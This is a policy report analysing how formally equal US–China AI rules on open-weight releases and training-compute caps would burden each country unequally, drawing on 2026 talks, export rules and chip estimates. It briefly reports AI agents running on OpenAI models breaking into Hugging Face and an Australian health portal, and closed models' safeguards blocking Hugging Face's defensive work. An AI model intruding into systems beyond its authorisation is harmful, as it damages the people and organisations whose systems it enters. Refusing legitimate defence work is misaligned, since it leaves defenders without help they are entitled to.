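# Formally equal AI rules with unequal effects on US and Chinese developers

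## When is a rule equal on paper but unequal in effect?

The United States and China have the strongest AI developers in the world, and during 2026 scientists, company heads and eventually the two presidents discussed shared limits on the technology. Such a limit can apply to both countries in identical words and still burden one far more. Lawyers use the term de facto discrimination when a rule's text treats everyone alike but one party fares worse because of how the rule operates. Trade tribunals and arms negotiators have argued over such rules for decades. AI rules are open to the same argument because the two countries' leading developers work differently. Several of the best-known Chinese developers let anyone download their models, while most of the leading American ones sell access to models they keep private and have more computing power to build them.

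Two clauses from an imaginary treaty make the problem concrete.

Under the weights clause, no party may let a developer publish the weights of a model above capability level C. Under the compute clause, no party may let a developer carry out a training run of more than N FLOP.

The wording names no country, and a diplomat could read both clauses aloud without giving away which side had drafted them.

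### Weights and compute

An AI model like those behind chatbots consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that multiplies them. The weights start out random. During training, a computer feeds the model a passage of text, measures how badly it predicted the next word, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Anyone with the finished file and enough hardware can run the model.

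A developer can publish that file, making an open-weight model that anyone may download, run and modify. Or it can keep the file on its own servers and let users send questions and receive answers, which makes a closed model. A closed developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. A developer that has published its weights can do none of this, because it doesn't control the copies and a user with modest skill can train the safeguards away.

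The loss of control can also help users. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council in September that his team had tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used an open model from China. A weights clause would therefore also harm people who download models but have never trained one.

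Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP per second is a different quantity, which measures a chip's speed. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has a rated speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take one chip 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, and 10,000 chips about 116 days. In practice it would take longer, because chips never sustain their rated speed. A limit on training compute is in effect a limit on developers who can run a building full of chips for months.

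Each clause has a trigger, the measurable condition that brings a developer under the rule. The compute clause's trigger is a count of operations, which a developer can work out before the run begins. The weights clause's trigger is a level of capability combined with a manner of release. Capability is harder to measure, because someone has to test the finished model and the score depends on the test and on how hard the testers try. But the operation count can understate a model's capability if the developer used distillation, which means training the model on the outputs of a stronger one.

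### Same words, same burden, same result

People who call a rule equal may mean any of three very different things. Suppose two households share one water supply during a drought. The big house uses 900 litres a day, 400 of them through a garden hose. The cottage uses 300 litres and has no garden. The village council has to cut water use by 400 litres a day, and it has three ways of treating the households equally.

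| What is equal | The council's rule | Big house afterwards | Cottage afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Nobody may use a hose | 500 litres (gives up 400) | 300 litres (gives up nothing) |
| Burden | Everybody cuts use by a third | 600 litres (gives up 300) | 200 litres (gives up 100) |
| Result | Everybody gets the same ration | 400 litres (gives up 500) | 400 litres (gains 100) |

All three rules save the same amount of water. The hose ban applies equally to both households on paper, but it burdens only the big house because of what the council chose to forbid. If the council had banned baths instead, and the big house had only showers, an equally impartial rule would have burdened the cottage.

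Equal burden is the hardest of the three to define. If each household cuts its water use by a third, the big house lets its lawn go brown, while the cottage may have to wash less. Equal cuts of 200 litres would be even harder on the cottage, leaving it with 100. Anyone who wants equal burdens must first choose a unit to measure them in, and much of the disagreement is about that choice.

A ceiling sets the same maximum for everyone. In the village, a ceiling of 500 litres would have had the same effect as the hose ban. A freeze holds each party at the level it has already reached, in this case 900 litres and 300 litres. Nobody has to cut back today, but the cottage can never use the extra water that a garden would need.

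Governments use words such as "balance" and "reciprocity" without saying which of these meanings they intend. In the trade part of the current US–China talks, for example, the two sides agreed to identify more favourable tariff treatment for $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Because the United States buys more from China than it sells there, the same $30 billion covers a larger share of American exports to China than of Chinese exports to the United States.

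In AI, equality of result would mean that neither country ends up ahead, which Washington openly does not want. President Trump said in November that "Whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's term for AI, "super intelligence". In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), the Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan interpreted the American position as an attempt to manage risks jointly while keeping the US lead. If he is right, an American negotiator could accept identically worded rules for both sides but would resist any that closed the gap.

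### Only those who would have done it

A rule burdens a party only if that party would otherwise have done what the rule forbids, so a legally binding rule may burden no one. Measuring a burden therefore requires a baseline of what would happen without the rule.

A developer's burden under the compute clause is the larger of zero and x − N, where x is the compute it would have spent on its largest run without the rule and N is the ceiling. Suppose, with invented figures, that N is 10^27 FLOP, that one developer plans a run of 5 × 10^27, and that another plans 5 × 10^26. The first gives up four-fifths of its run and the second gives up nothing. If the second developer's planned run quadruples to 2 × 10^27 over the next two years, the same ceiling takes away half of it. A ceiling's unevenness at signature is therefore a poor guide to its unevenness five years later, and a negotiator whose country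 is behind today may be agreeing to a limit that will bind in the years when it expected to catch up.

The choice of baseline is open to dispute, and arithmetic can't settle it. American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, presumably reduce what Chinese developers can plan. If the baseline includes the controls, a ceiling appears to cause China almost no loss. If it excludes them, x is larger and so is the loss.

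The effect of the weights clause depends on whether a developer planned to publish its weights. A developer that always meant to keep them private gives up nothing, however capable its model, and may gain because a competitor offering free models has left the market. A developer whose business depends on publication must change its business or stay below level C. The clause lets both train any model they like.

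### Neutral rules and rules about origin

Neither clause depends on where a developer comes from, so both are origin-neutral. An origin-based rule applies to developers because of their country, and the United States issued a new one while the two governments were preparing to meet. On 16 November 2026, its Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres in third countries. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments of such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. On that description, a Singaporean data-centre company needs a licence and an American competitor in Singapore does not. Although the rule is aimed at China, it distinguishes American companies from all others.

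A rule that names a country openly treats companies differently by country, but the uneven burdens of an origin-neutral rule can have two explanations. The drafters may have looked for a trigger that picks out the other side's companies without naming them, or the forbidden act may be dangerous and one side happens to do more of it. Either could explain the weights clause. If nearly every developer that publishes the weights of models above level C is Chinese, a rule triggered by publishing weights covers nearly the same companies as a rule triggered by being Chinese. Yet nobody can recall a published file, which is a reason to treat publication differently whoever does it. A Chinese developer could also avoid the rule by closing its models, which would not help if the rule applied by nationality. An effects test considers both how a rule's burdens fall and whether a legitimate aim explains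 the difference, so uneven burdens alone do not decide the outcome.

### Where the two governments stand

Both clauses are hypothetical. As far as public statements and press accounts from September to December 2026 show, Washington and Beijing are not negotiating either one. They have agreed to talk and to warn each other when something goes wrong.

Talks began in New York on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry called it the countries' first dialogue on AI, and Roytburg reports that the US proposed a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents relevant to national security. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *Bessent says China and the US will meet again on AI safety in Shenzhen in two months* reports that Bessent described the agenda to CNBC as runaway agents and non-state actors, including those in the cyber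 field, and expected officials to meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. On the morning of his 24 September summit with Xi Jinping, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same.

The summit nevertheless produced two texts, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by" November, while China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in" November. Both announced the same communication channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would call for a message.

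That gap matters because a duty to notify is itself an origin-neutral rule. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He said each government would first need a domestic system requiring its big AI companies to report. Both incidents that VOA lists beside his remark, the Hugging Face break-in and an intrusion into an Australian health portal, involved OpenAI's agents. If that were the trigger and future incidents resembled those of 2026, most of the warnings would go from Washington to Beijing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A threshold that high would produce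 fewer messages from either side.

Bessent discussed the subject again on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations. He said the dialogue would advance at Shenzhen and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said their interests would not always coincide. The Reuters account, published in The Straits Times as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), contains no proposal to limit weights or compute, and exchanging test methods does not bind anyone in the sense above.

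Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The American side made two larger claims the next day. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us", a change from September, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not specify their content, a date or a process. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. VOA found no mention of that agreement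 in any written statement from the talks, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The round due in November may not have taken place. On 17 November it had not yet happened, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported finding no public information on who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. In December, the South China Morning Post reported that the status of both the dialogue and the channel was unclear and that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at Shenzhen, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. The governments could still count the presidents' conversation as the promised "exchange",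 since neither text defines the word.

Calls for actual limits have come mostly from outside the talks. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, has proposed a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors, as a principle for legislation. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, answered that "Development is paramount" and that restrictions should target systems able to exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. He did not tie the restrictions to compute or the release of weights. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

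## How would limits on releasing open-weight models fall on each country?

A limit on releasing model weights would restrict developers that publish their best models. In 2026 these were mostly Chinese, while US companies mostly kept their best models private. The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as builders of proprietary systems. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, a July analysis, estimated that Chinese laboratories supplied practically all the world's up-to-date open language models.

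Two of China's largest technology companies are exceptions to this pattern. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). Alibaba has published most of its Qwen models but sells Qwen 3 Max only as a service. The last column of the table gives the date of each description because any of these companies may change its policy with its next release.

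| Developer | Leading model | Weights | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | October 2026 |
| OpenAI (US) | GPT series | Closed | July 2026 |
| Google (US) | Gemini series | Closed | July 2026 |
| DeepSeek (China) | V4.1 Flash | Open | October 2026 |
| Xiaomi (China) | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Open | October 2026 |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3 | Open | July 2026 |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM series | Open | July 2026 |
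| Alibaba (China) | Qwen Max series | Closed | August 2026 |
| ByteDance (China) | Doubao | Closed | August 2026 |

American companies release some open-weight models. OpenAI released two, under the name gpt-oss, in August 2025, and Google releases a family called Gemma. But both companies keep the weights of their strongest models private.

Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones for the first time in 2025, Cheung and Wang report, and outside developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Qwen, the largest such family on Hugging Face. China's industry ministry put worldwide downloads of Chinese open models above 10 billion in July 2026, according to Sing Tao Headline's *國產AI下載量突破100億次 機械人銷量佔全球70%* (2026). Download counts exaggerate use, since a company's servers may fetch the same file many times.

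The gap between open and closed models determines when a limit on releasing weights would start to bind. In October 2026 DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 45 on Artificial Analysis's index, which combines many tests into one figure, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever*. V4.1 Flash ranked second among large open models. Nobody can convert the 13-point gap into months with much confidence, and estimates in months vary widely. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* put Chinese models about seven months behind in July, without giving a method. Anthropic wrote the same month that distillation could bring the Chinese frontier to within a few months of the American one. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that a shortage of computing power left China two years behind.

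Suppose negotiators set C at the level Claude Opus 5.5 had reached by October 2026. The first open developer would reach the limit in May 2027 if the lag were seven months, and in October 2028 if it were two years.

### Why Chinese companies publish

The first reason is scarce compute. Liang told the same investors that China had 5% as much computing power as the United States. Cheung and Wang also cite a large gap in spending, with the four largest American technology companies putting at least $350 billion into AI in 2025 and their Chinese counterparts together putting in under $40 billion. A developer needs chips to run its models for customers as well as to train them, but people who download a model supply their own chips. Outside developers also improve the models they download, which gives a company with few chips some of the benefit of a larger laboratory.

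Foreign customers' distrust also gives Chinese developers a reason to release open weights. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, said in an interview that the company's flagship model was closed in 2024 and that the success of DeepSeek's open R1 model changed its leaders' minds. He said a Chinese company that wants American customers has to be open because "people just don't accept your API". An API is the connection through which a customer's software sends questions to a model on the developer's servers, so using a Chinese one means sending data to a Chinese company. A customer who downloads the weights can run the model on a machine in the United States without sending the developer any data.

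Publishing weights also helps Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia's position rests partly on CUDA, the programming tools that most AI engineers already know. When a developer publishes its weights, Huawei's engineers can tune their own chips for that model without anyone's permission. DeepSeek has also published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash to customers on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to UDN's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1*. A limit on releasing weights wouldn't forbid publishing that code, but the code is much less useful to other companies without the model it runs.

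The Chinese government has its own interest in open weights, because ministries, banks and the army can run a model offline, on secret data, without a supplier who could cut them off. This use would mostly survive a ban on publication, since a developer can hand its weights to a ministry under contract. A ban would be a greater threat to the benefits China gets from foreign use of its models. Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Qwen, for example, and Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, argues that countries that adopt China's open models will also accept the technical standards that come with them.

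A Chinese developer that had to close its models could replace some of what it lost by charging for access and sharing weights privately with Huawei. Foreign trust would be much harder to replace, because the customers Li described object to using the Chinese company's servers, and they could not use a closed model any other way.

### Three versions of the rule

The simplest limit is a ban on releasing open-weight models above a set capability level, and whom it affects depends on the level. Suppose, for illustration, that negotiators used the Artificial Analysis index. With the limit at 40, DeepSeek could not have published V4.1 Flash in its October form, while Anthropic could keep selling access to a closed model that scores 58. With the limit at 50, on the same scores, the ban would stop neither company and would take effect only when an open model reached 50. A Chinese company near the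 limit could follow Alibaba in publishing its smaller models and renting out the largest, so the ban would cost DeepSeek or Moonshot roughly the difference between its present business and Alibaba's.

A security review before release could work differently. If it covers closed models too, American developers would face it first, because their models are more capable and would reach any threshold earlier. They already have some experience of this. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable and Mythos models, and the company switched both off worldwide because it couldn't check users' nationality at login, according to Reuters' *Beijing weighs curbs on overseas access to China's advanced AI models*. The government also asked OpenAI to give selected partners a preview of GPT-5.6 for evaluation, The News International reports.

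Requiring every model to pass the same safety review could still have unequal effects. If reviewers test models with the filters that block dangerous requests switched on, a closed model could pass because of those filters. An open model with the same abilities could fail, because reviewers have to assume that some users will remove the filters. Testing every model without its filters would give the two the same result, but it might keep both off the market, even if the closed model's filters work well. If each government reviews its own companies, one may also apply the shared written standard strictly while the other treats it as a formality.

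The third version, a duty to keep safeguards that users cannot remove, resembles an ordinary product-safety standard. Closed developers can more or less meet it today because their safeguards sit on their own servers, but open developers have no dependable way to meet it, since users can retrain a model once they have the file. Unless the duty started at some level of capability, it would in effect ban releasing any open-weight model, which makes it potentially the harshest of the three for Chinese companies. Its burden could also change the most. Anthropic points to its research with AE Studio on modular training as one promising way to make open models safer. If some such method turned out to work, developers in both countries could meet the duty with extra engineering work.

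### A rule with the opposite effect

The Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued in January 2025, would have burdened developers of closed models rather than open ones. It would have required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models to any country but left published weights unrestricted, Cheung and Wang explain. The rule counted a model as advanced if it was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

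The framework's trigger, like that of the weights clause, depended on both a technical threshold and how a model was released. An American laboratory would have needed a licence to keep a copy of its best closed model on servers abroad, but a company that published its weights would not, and Chinese developers were the most inclined to publish. Few of them could have come near the threshold anyway. ChinaTalk notes that as late as October 2026, the Chinese models with the most training compute had used roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold.

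The exemption has a practical reason, which is that a government can license the transfer of a file from one holder to another but has no transfer to license once the file is public. However, it also meant that a company could escape the rule by publishing its weights, exactly what the weights clause would forbid. The Trump administration withdrew the framework two days before it was due to take effect, so no laboratory ever had to comply with it, and its burden can only be inferred. According to Cheung and Wang, no replacement has appeared and Washington now has no legal means of controlling published weights.

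### Would China lose more?

Limits would fall more heavily on Chinese developers than on American ones, at least with the current line-up. Four of the six Chinese companies in the table would have to change how they release their best models once those models passed level C, and none of the three American companies would. ByteDance, whose models are already closed, would probably gain. The effect on Alibaba is harder to predict. Chinese media reported a dispute there in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who wanted the revenue from selling access, and a ban would strengthen the managers' case.

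The effect on each country looks different when companies that use models are counted. On 24 July 2026, 25 firms, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". According to *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models* (Ergocun, 2026), they argued that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced systems without training them from scratch, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. Some of the signatories have commercial reasons, since Nvidia and the cloud companies earn money when people anywhere can run a capable model. On 22 July, more than 200 startups had written to the Trump administration to oppose an outright ban on foreign open models.

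Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the companies with the most to sell through closed models, were missing from the letter when it appeared. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reports that OpenAI added its name later. American companies are therefore divided over open weights, and an American negotiator who offered to limit their release would be trading away something that many of those companies want.

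*Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) reports the signatories' warning that restrictions would push users towards Chinese systems. This is a good objection to a rule that binds only American companies, but it would be much weaker against a treaty clause that bound both countries. Such a clause would also remove the best Chinese open models, so users would have to turn to developers elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, or to closed services. The objection about cost and dependence would become stronger, because American startups would lose the cheapest models they now use.

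In September, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry rejected American accusations that Chinese firms distil American models on an industrial scale. According to Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026), the spokesperson said that China's open models were available to American companies and that those companies had disclosed extensive distillation of the Chinese models in their own reports, but did not name any company. If the claim is even partly right, limits on releasing open-weight models would slow some American developers as well as American users.

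Overall, the clause would hurt Chinese developers more than American developers, and it would also meaningfully hurt American users. Whether China as a whole would lose more than the United States is less certain. That depends on how much China benefits from its companies' foreign following and on what Beijing would have let them release without the clause.

### Beijing's own limits

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed developers to release the weights of such a capable model. Chinese officials and scholars were already discussing whether to allow such releases. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of regulation at a May roundtable convened by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court, according to Cheung and Wang. Developers of basic open-source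 technology would file paperwork with a regulator. Strategic and frontier technology would face security assessment and export controls. Core technology related to national security would in principle stay unpublished or be released only within a tightly controlled scope. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, such as any whose weights would help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

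On 7 July Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people familiar with the discussions, that China's commerce ministry had spent a month meeting firms including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, both closed and open. The officials also raised the possibility of treating leaks of proprietary AI technology as a national security offence.

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries followed with a draft rule that would require an export licence for the core technology of large models, including their weights. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three triggers, any one of which is enough: at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute, at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers in the weights file), or a place in the global top ten for certain capabilities. When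 ChinaTalk examined the draft, no Chinese model had reached the compute threshold, but four had reached the parameter threshold, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. V4.1 Flash, at 552 billion parameters, falls well below it. More models will reach it soon, since Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

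Beijing's draft export controls would cover model weights but not access through an API or an app. The ministries also propose to exempt anything already public and to give open-source releases "automatic authorization", as Akin puts it, so the controls may restrict Chinese open-weight releases less than they first appear to. While the draft is under discussion, exporters must register before they transfer listed technology abroad. Within a week of the announcement, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed their open releases, according to a state-media commentary account quoted in etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026). In early December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal.

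A weights clause in a treaty would block only those Chinese releases above level C that Beijing would otherwise have allowed. If the October draft takes effect as written, Beijing would allow nearly all of them, so the treaty would restrict China almost as much as if the draft had never existed. If Beijing instead adopted something like Chen's top tier and applied it to the same models, the treaty would block almost nothing that Chinese law did not already block. The draft makes it easier for Beijing to adopt such a tier, because a ministry that issues licences automatically could later use the same system to refuse them.

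Even if a treaty matched Chinese law exactly, Beijing would lose the freedom to relax its own licensing whenever Chinese companies' need for foreign users outweighed the state's need for secrecy. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, expects the pressure on China to be towards restriction. He told The News International that China will have to accept that some models will eventually become dangerous.

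ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public technology gives Chinese companies a reason to release their next models before the rules become final. A treaty with an announced starting date would give all developers in both countries who have a publishable model the same reason to release it early.

### Anthropic's argument, and a reply

Anthropic made the most developed case for treating models alike wherever they come from, in a statement from late July 2026. The company, which publishes none of its leading models, said that it had never advocated a ban on open weights, and it distinguished two dangers that the debate tends to treat as one. The first is that an authoritarian government builds stronger AI than the United States has. This danger does not depend on publication, since the most dangerous model might be one that a laboratory trained in secret and gave only to the army.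 The second is that criminals or terrorists misuse a capable model. Open models may carry more of this risk, but that is equally true of American and Chinese models. Stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, since a business with a reputation to lose is an unlikely attacker.

The company concludes from this that every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should undergo mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, and that weaker models should be exempt. It adds that the testing would have to be global to work, so the Chinese government would have to take part. It also wants tighter controls on chips for China and a crackdown on distillation, both of which would fall almost entirely on Chinese companies.

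Even granting that risk does not depend on a model's country, a test that ignores nationality can still fall harder on Chinese developers. The inability to withdraw a model counts against every open release, and China's leading developers make most of those. Anthropic would probably accept that result if testing supported it, since it says that testing should show whether open models are more dangerous. The best reply is that a test of dangers may not be enough, because open models also have uses in defence that such a test would leave out. The industry letter states that "relying solely on closed models is not inherently safe", because intruders can breach them and outsiders may not see them fail.

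The reply's strongest example is Hugging Face's defence against the July break-in. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, Yacine Jernite, the company's head of machine learning, named Anthropic's own Fable 5 as the closed model whose safeguards had got in the way and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 as the open model that replaced it. This is a single case, and a closed developer could address the problem by giving vetted defenders a less restricted version, though a company under attack may not have time to apply for one.

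Anthropic bases its answer on biological risk. It fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defenders would need years to respond. Cyber defenders can use the same model as the attackers within the hour, but vaccine makers still have to run trials and build factories. A review could therefore reasonably be stricter about a model's biological abilities than about its ability to find software flaws. That would let Chinese companies publish more of their current models, and it is close to the list of forbidden models that Huang Li has proposed in China.

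## How would a cap on computing power fall on each country?

A cap on computing power would normally constrain American developers before Chinese ones, because the Americans have far more chips and train larger models. Estimates of the American lead differ widely, mostly because analysts count different chips. Whether a cap would help China catch up depends on its design. "Cap" could mean at least four different rules, and two of them would leave the American lead unchanged.

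### How much computing power each country has

Analysts usually measure AI chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip half as fast as Nvidia's H100 counts as half an H100. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), the AI research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It combined sales estimates, company accounts and its own analysis of large data centres. Google alone owned about 25%, or 5 million H100-equivalents, which implies a world total of about 20 million and a Chinese total of about 1 million. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American operators of data centres (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together held 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

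This count leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent from foreign cloud providers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* separately estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median brings the Chinese total to about 1.7 million. Some of the evidence for smuggling is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

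ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated from demand that China's AI industry would need about 2.8 million chips. A separate estimate based on supply was nearly the same, although the author warns that both could be wrong and agree only by coincidence.

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much US computing power China rents through the cloud. The post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100-equivalents and an upper bound of about 9 million. The upper bound would be nearly half of all the advanced chips sold since 2022.

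*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, projected 14.3 million American AI chips and 4.6 million Chinese ones by the end of 2025. CSIS notes that the gap in computing power is larger, because American chips are better.

| Estimate for end of 2025 | What it counts | China | United States | China as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
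| Epoch AI | H100-equivalents owned, without smuggling | 1.0 million | 14.2 million | 7% |
| Epoch AI, median for smuggling added | H100-equivalents owned | 1.7 million | 14.2 million | 12% |
| ChinaTalk | H100-equivalents that demand implies | 2.8 million | 14.2 million | 20% |
| CSIS | Chips of any strength | 4.6 million | 14.3 million | 32% |

The percentages are calculated from the published figures. The American total in the first three rows covers only the five big operators, so the true percentages are somewhat lower.

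Liang's reported estimate that China has 5% of America's computing power is close to the lowest figure in the table. But minutes of the meeting seen by the Chinese news outlet Yicai apply a similar fraction to DeepSeek alone. Zhang reported in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that DeepSeek believes it has achieved results comparable to those of leading American companies with about one-twentieth of their computing power. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes, and Bloomberg had not verified the transcript that circulated online, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). The same article reports that DeepSeek suspended a funding round partly because the leak frustrated Liang, which suggests that at least some of it was genuine. Even so, a remark about one company is weak evidence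 for a national total, and Epoch's estimates are the better guide.

### The largest training runs, and spending

Developers of the strongest American models rarely publish how much computing power they use in training, so outsiders have to estimate it from the size of the computers. According to CSIS, the leading American training cluster, xAI's in Memphis, had about 100,000 chips. Assuming those were H100s that spent 90 days on one model at 40% of their rated speed, the run would use about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, some fifteen times the 2 × 10^25 FLOP of the largest Chinese training runs. CSIS expected American clusters to grow to 300,000–500,000 chips, so the current figure could be much higher.

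The leaked minutes point to a gap of similar size. Liang reportedly said that the largest AI models had about 800 billion active parameters (those a model uses for each word it processes), while China's most advanced had tens of billions. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to both the number of active parameters and the amount of text, so a model with ten times as many active parameters needs about ten times the compute to train on the same text.

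Liang said DeepSeek would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a model of that size, according to Xataka's *Cuatro chips de Huawei por uno de Nvidia*. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that Huawei had allocated it 16,000, or 8% of the 200,000 it would need. DeepSeek's whole stock was equivalent to about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, and most of it had arrived in the previous two months.

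The gap in spending is of the same order. By Cheung and Wang's figures, the largest American technology companies spent about nine times as much as the largest Chinese ones in 2025. SAN's *The US is winning the AI race* says that China spent 23 times less, but doesn't explain which spending it compared. DeepSeek's first funding round raised about $7 billion, a record for a Chinese start-up. According to the minutes, Liang said that even the whole sum would not pay for a model as large as the biggest American ones.

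### Four rules that people call caps

A ceiling can limit either the FLOP in any single training run or the total H100-equivalents a country may have. People also use "cap" to mean a freeze at each country's present level or a cut of the same percentage from that level.

Suppose the largest American training run today uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest Chinese run uses 5 × 10^25, and both grow fivefold a year. Negotiators set a cap of 10^27 FLOP per run. A run of size x grows to x × 5^t after t years, so it reaches a cap N when t = log(N/x) / log 5. The American run has to double to reach the cap, which takes about 5 months. The Chinese run has to grow twentyfold, which takes about 22 months. From then on, the largest runs in both countries are the same size.

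| Largest run | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 10 times |
| In two years, no rule | 1.25 × 10^28 | 1.25 × 10^27 | 10 times |
| In two years, ceiling of 10^27 | 10^27 | 10^27 | None |
| In two years, freeze | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 10 times |
| In two years, 50% cut | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 10 times |

The ceiling is the only rule in the table that ends the tenfold US lead, and it reduces US training runs far more than Chinese ones. After two years under the ceiling, the US run is 92% smaller than it would otherwise have been, and the Chinese run is 20% smaller. The freeze and the cut preserve the lead because they reduce both countries' runs by the same proportion, 96% under the freeze and 98% under the cut.

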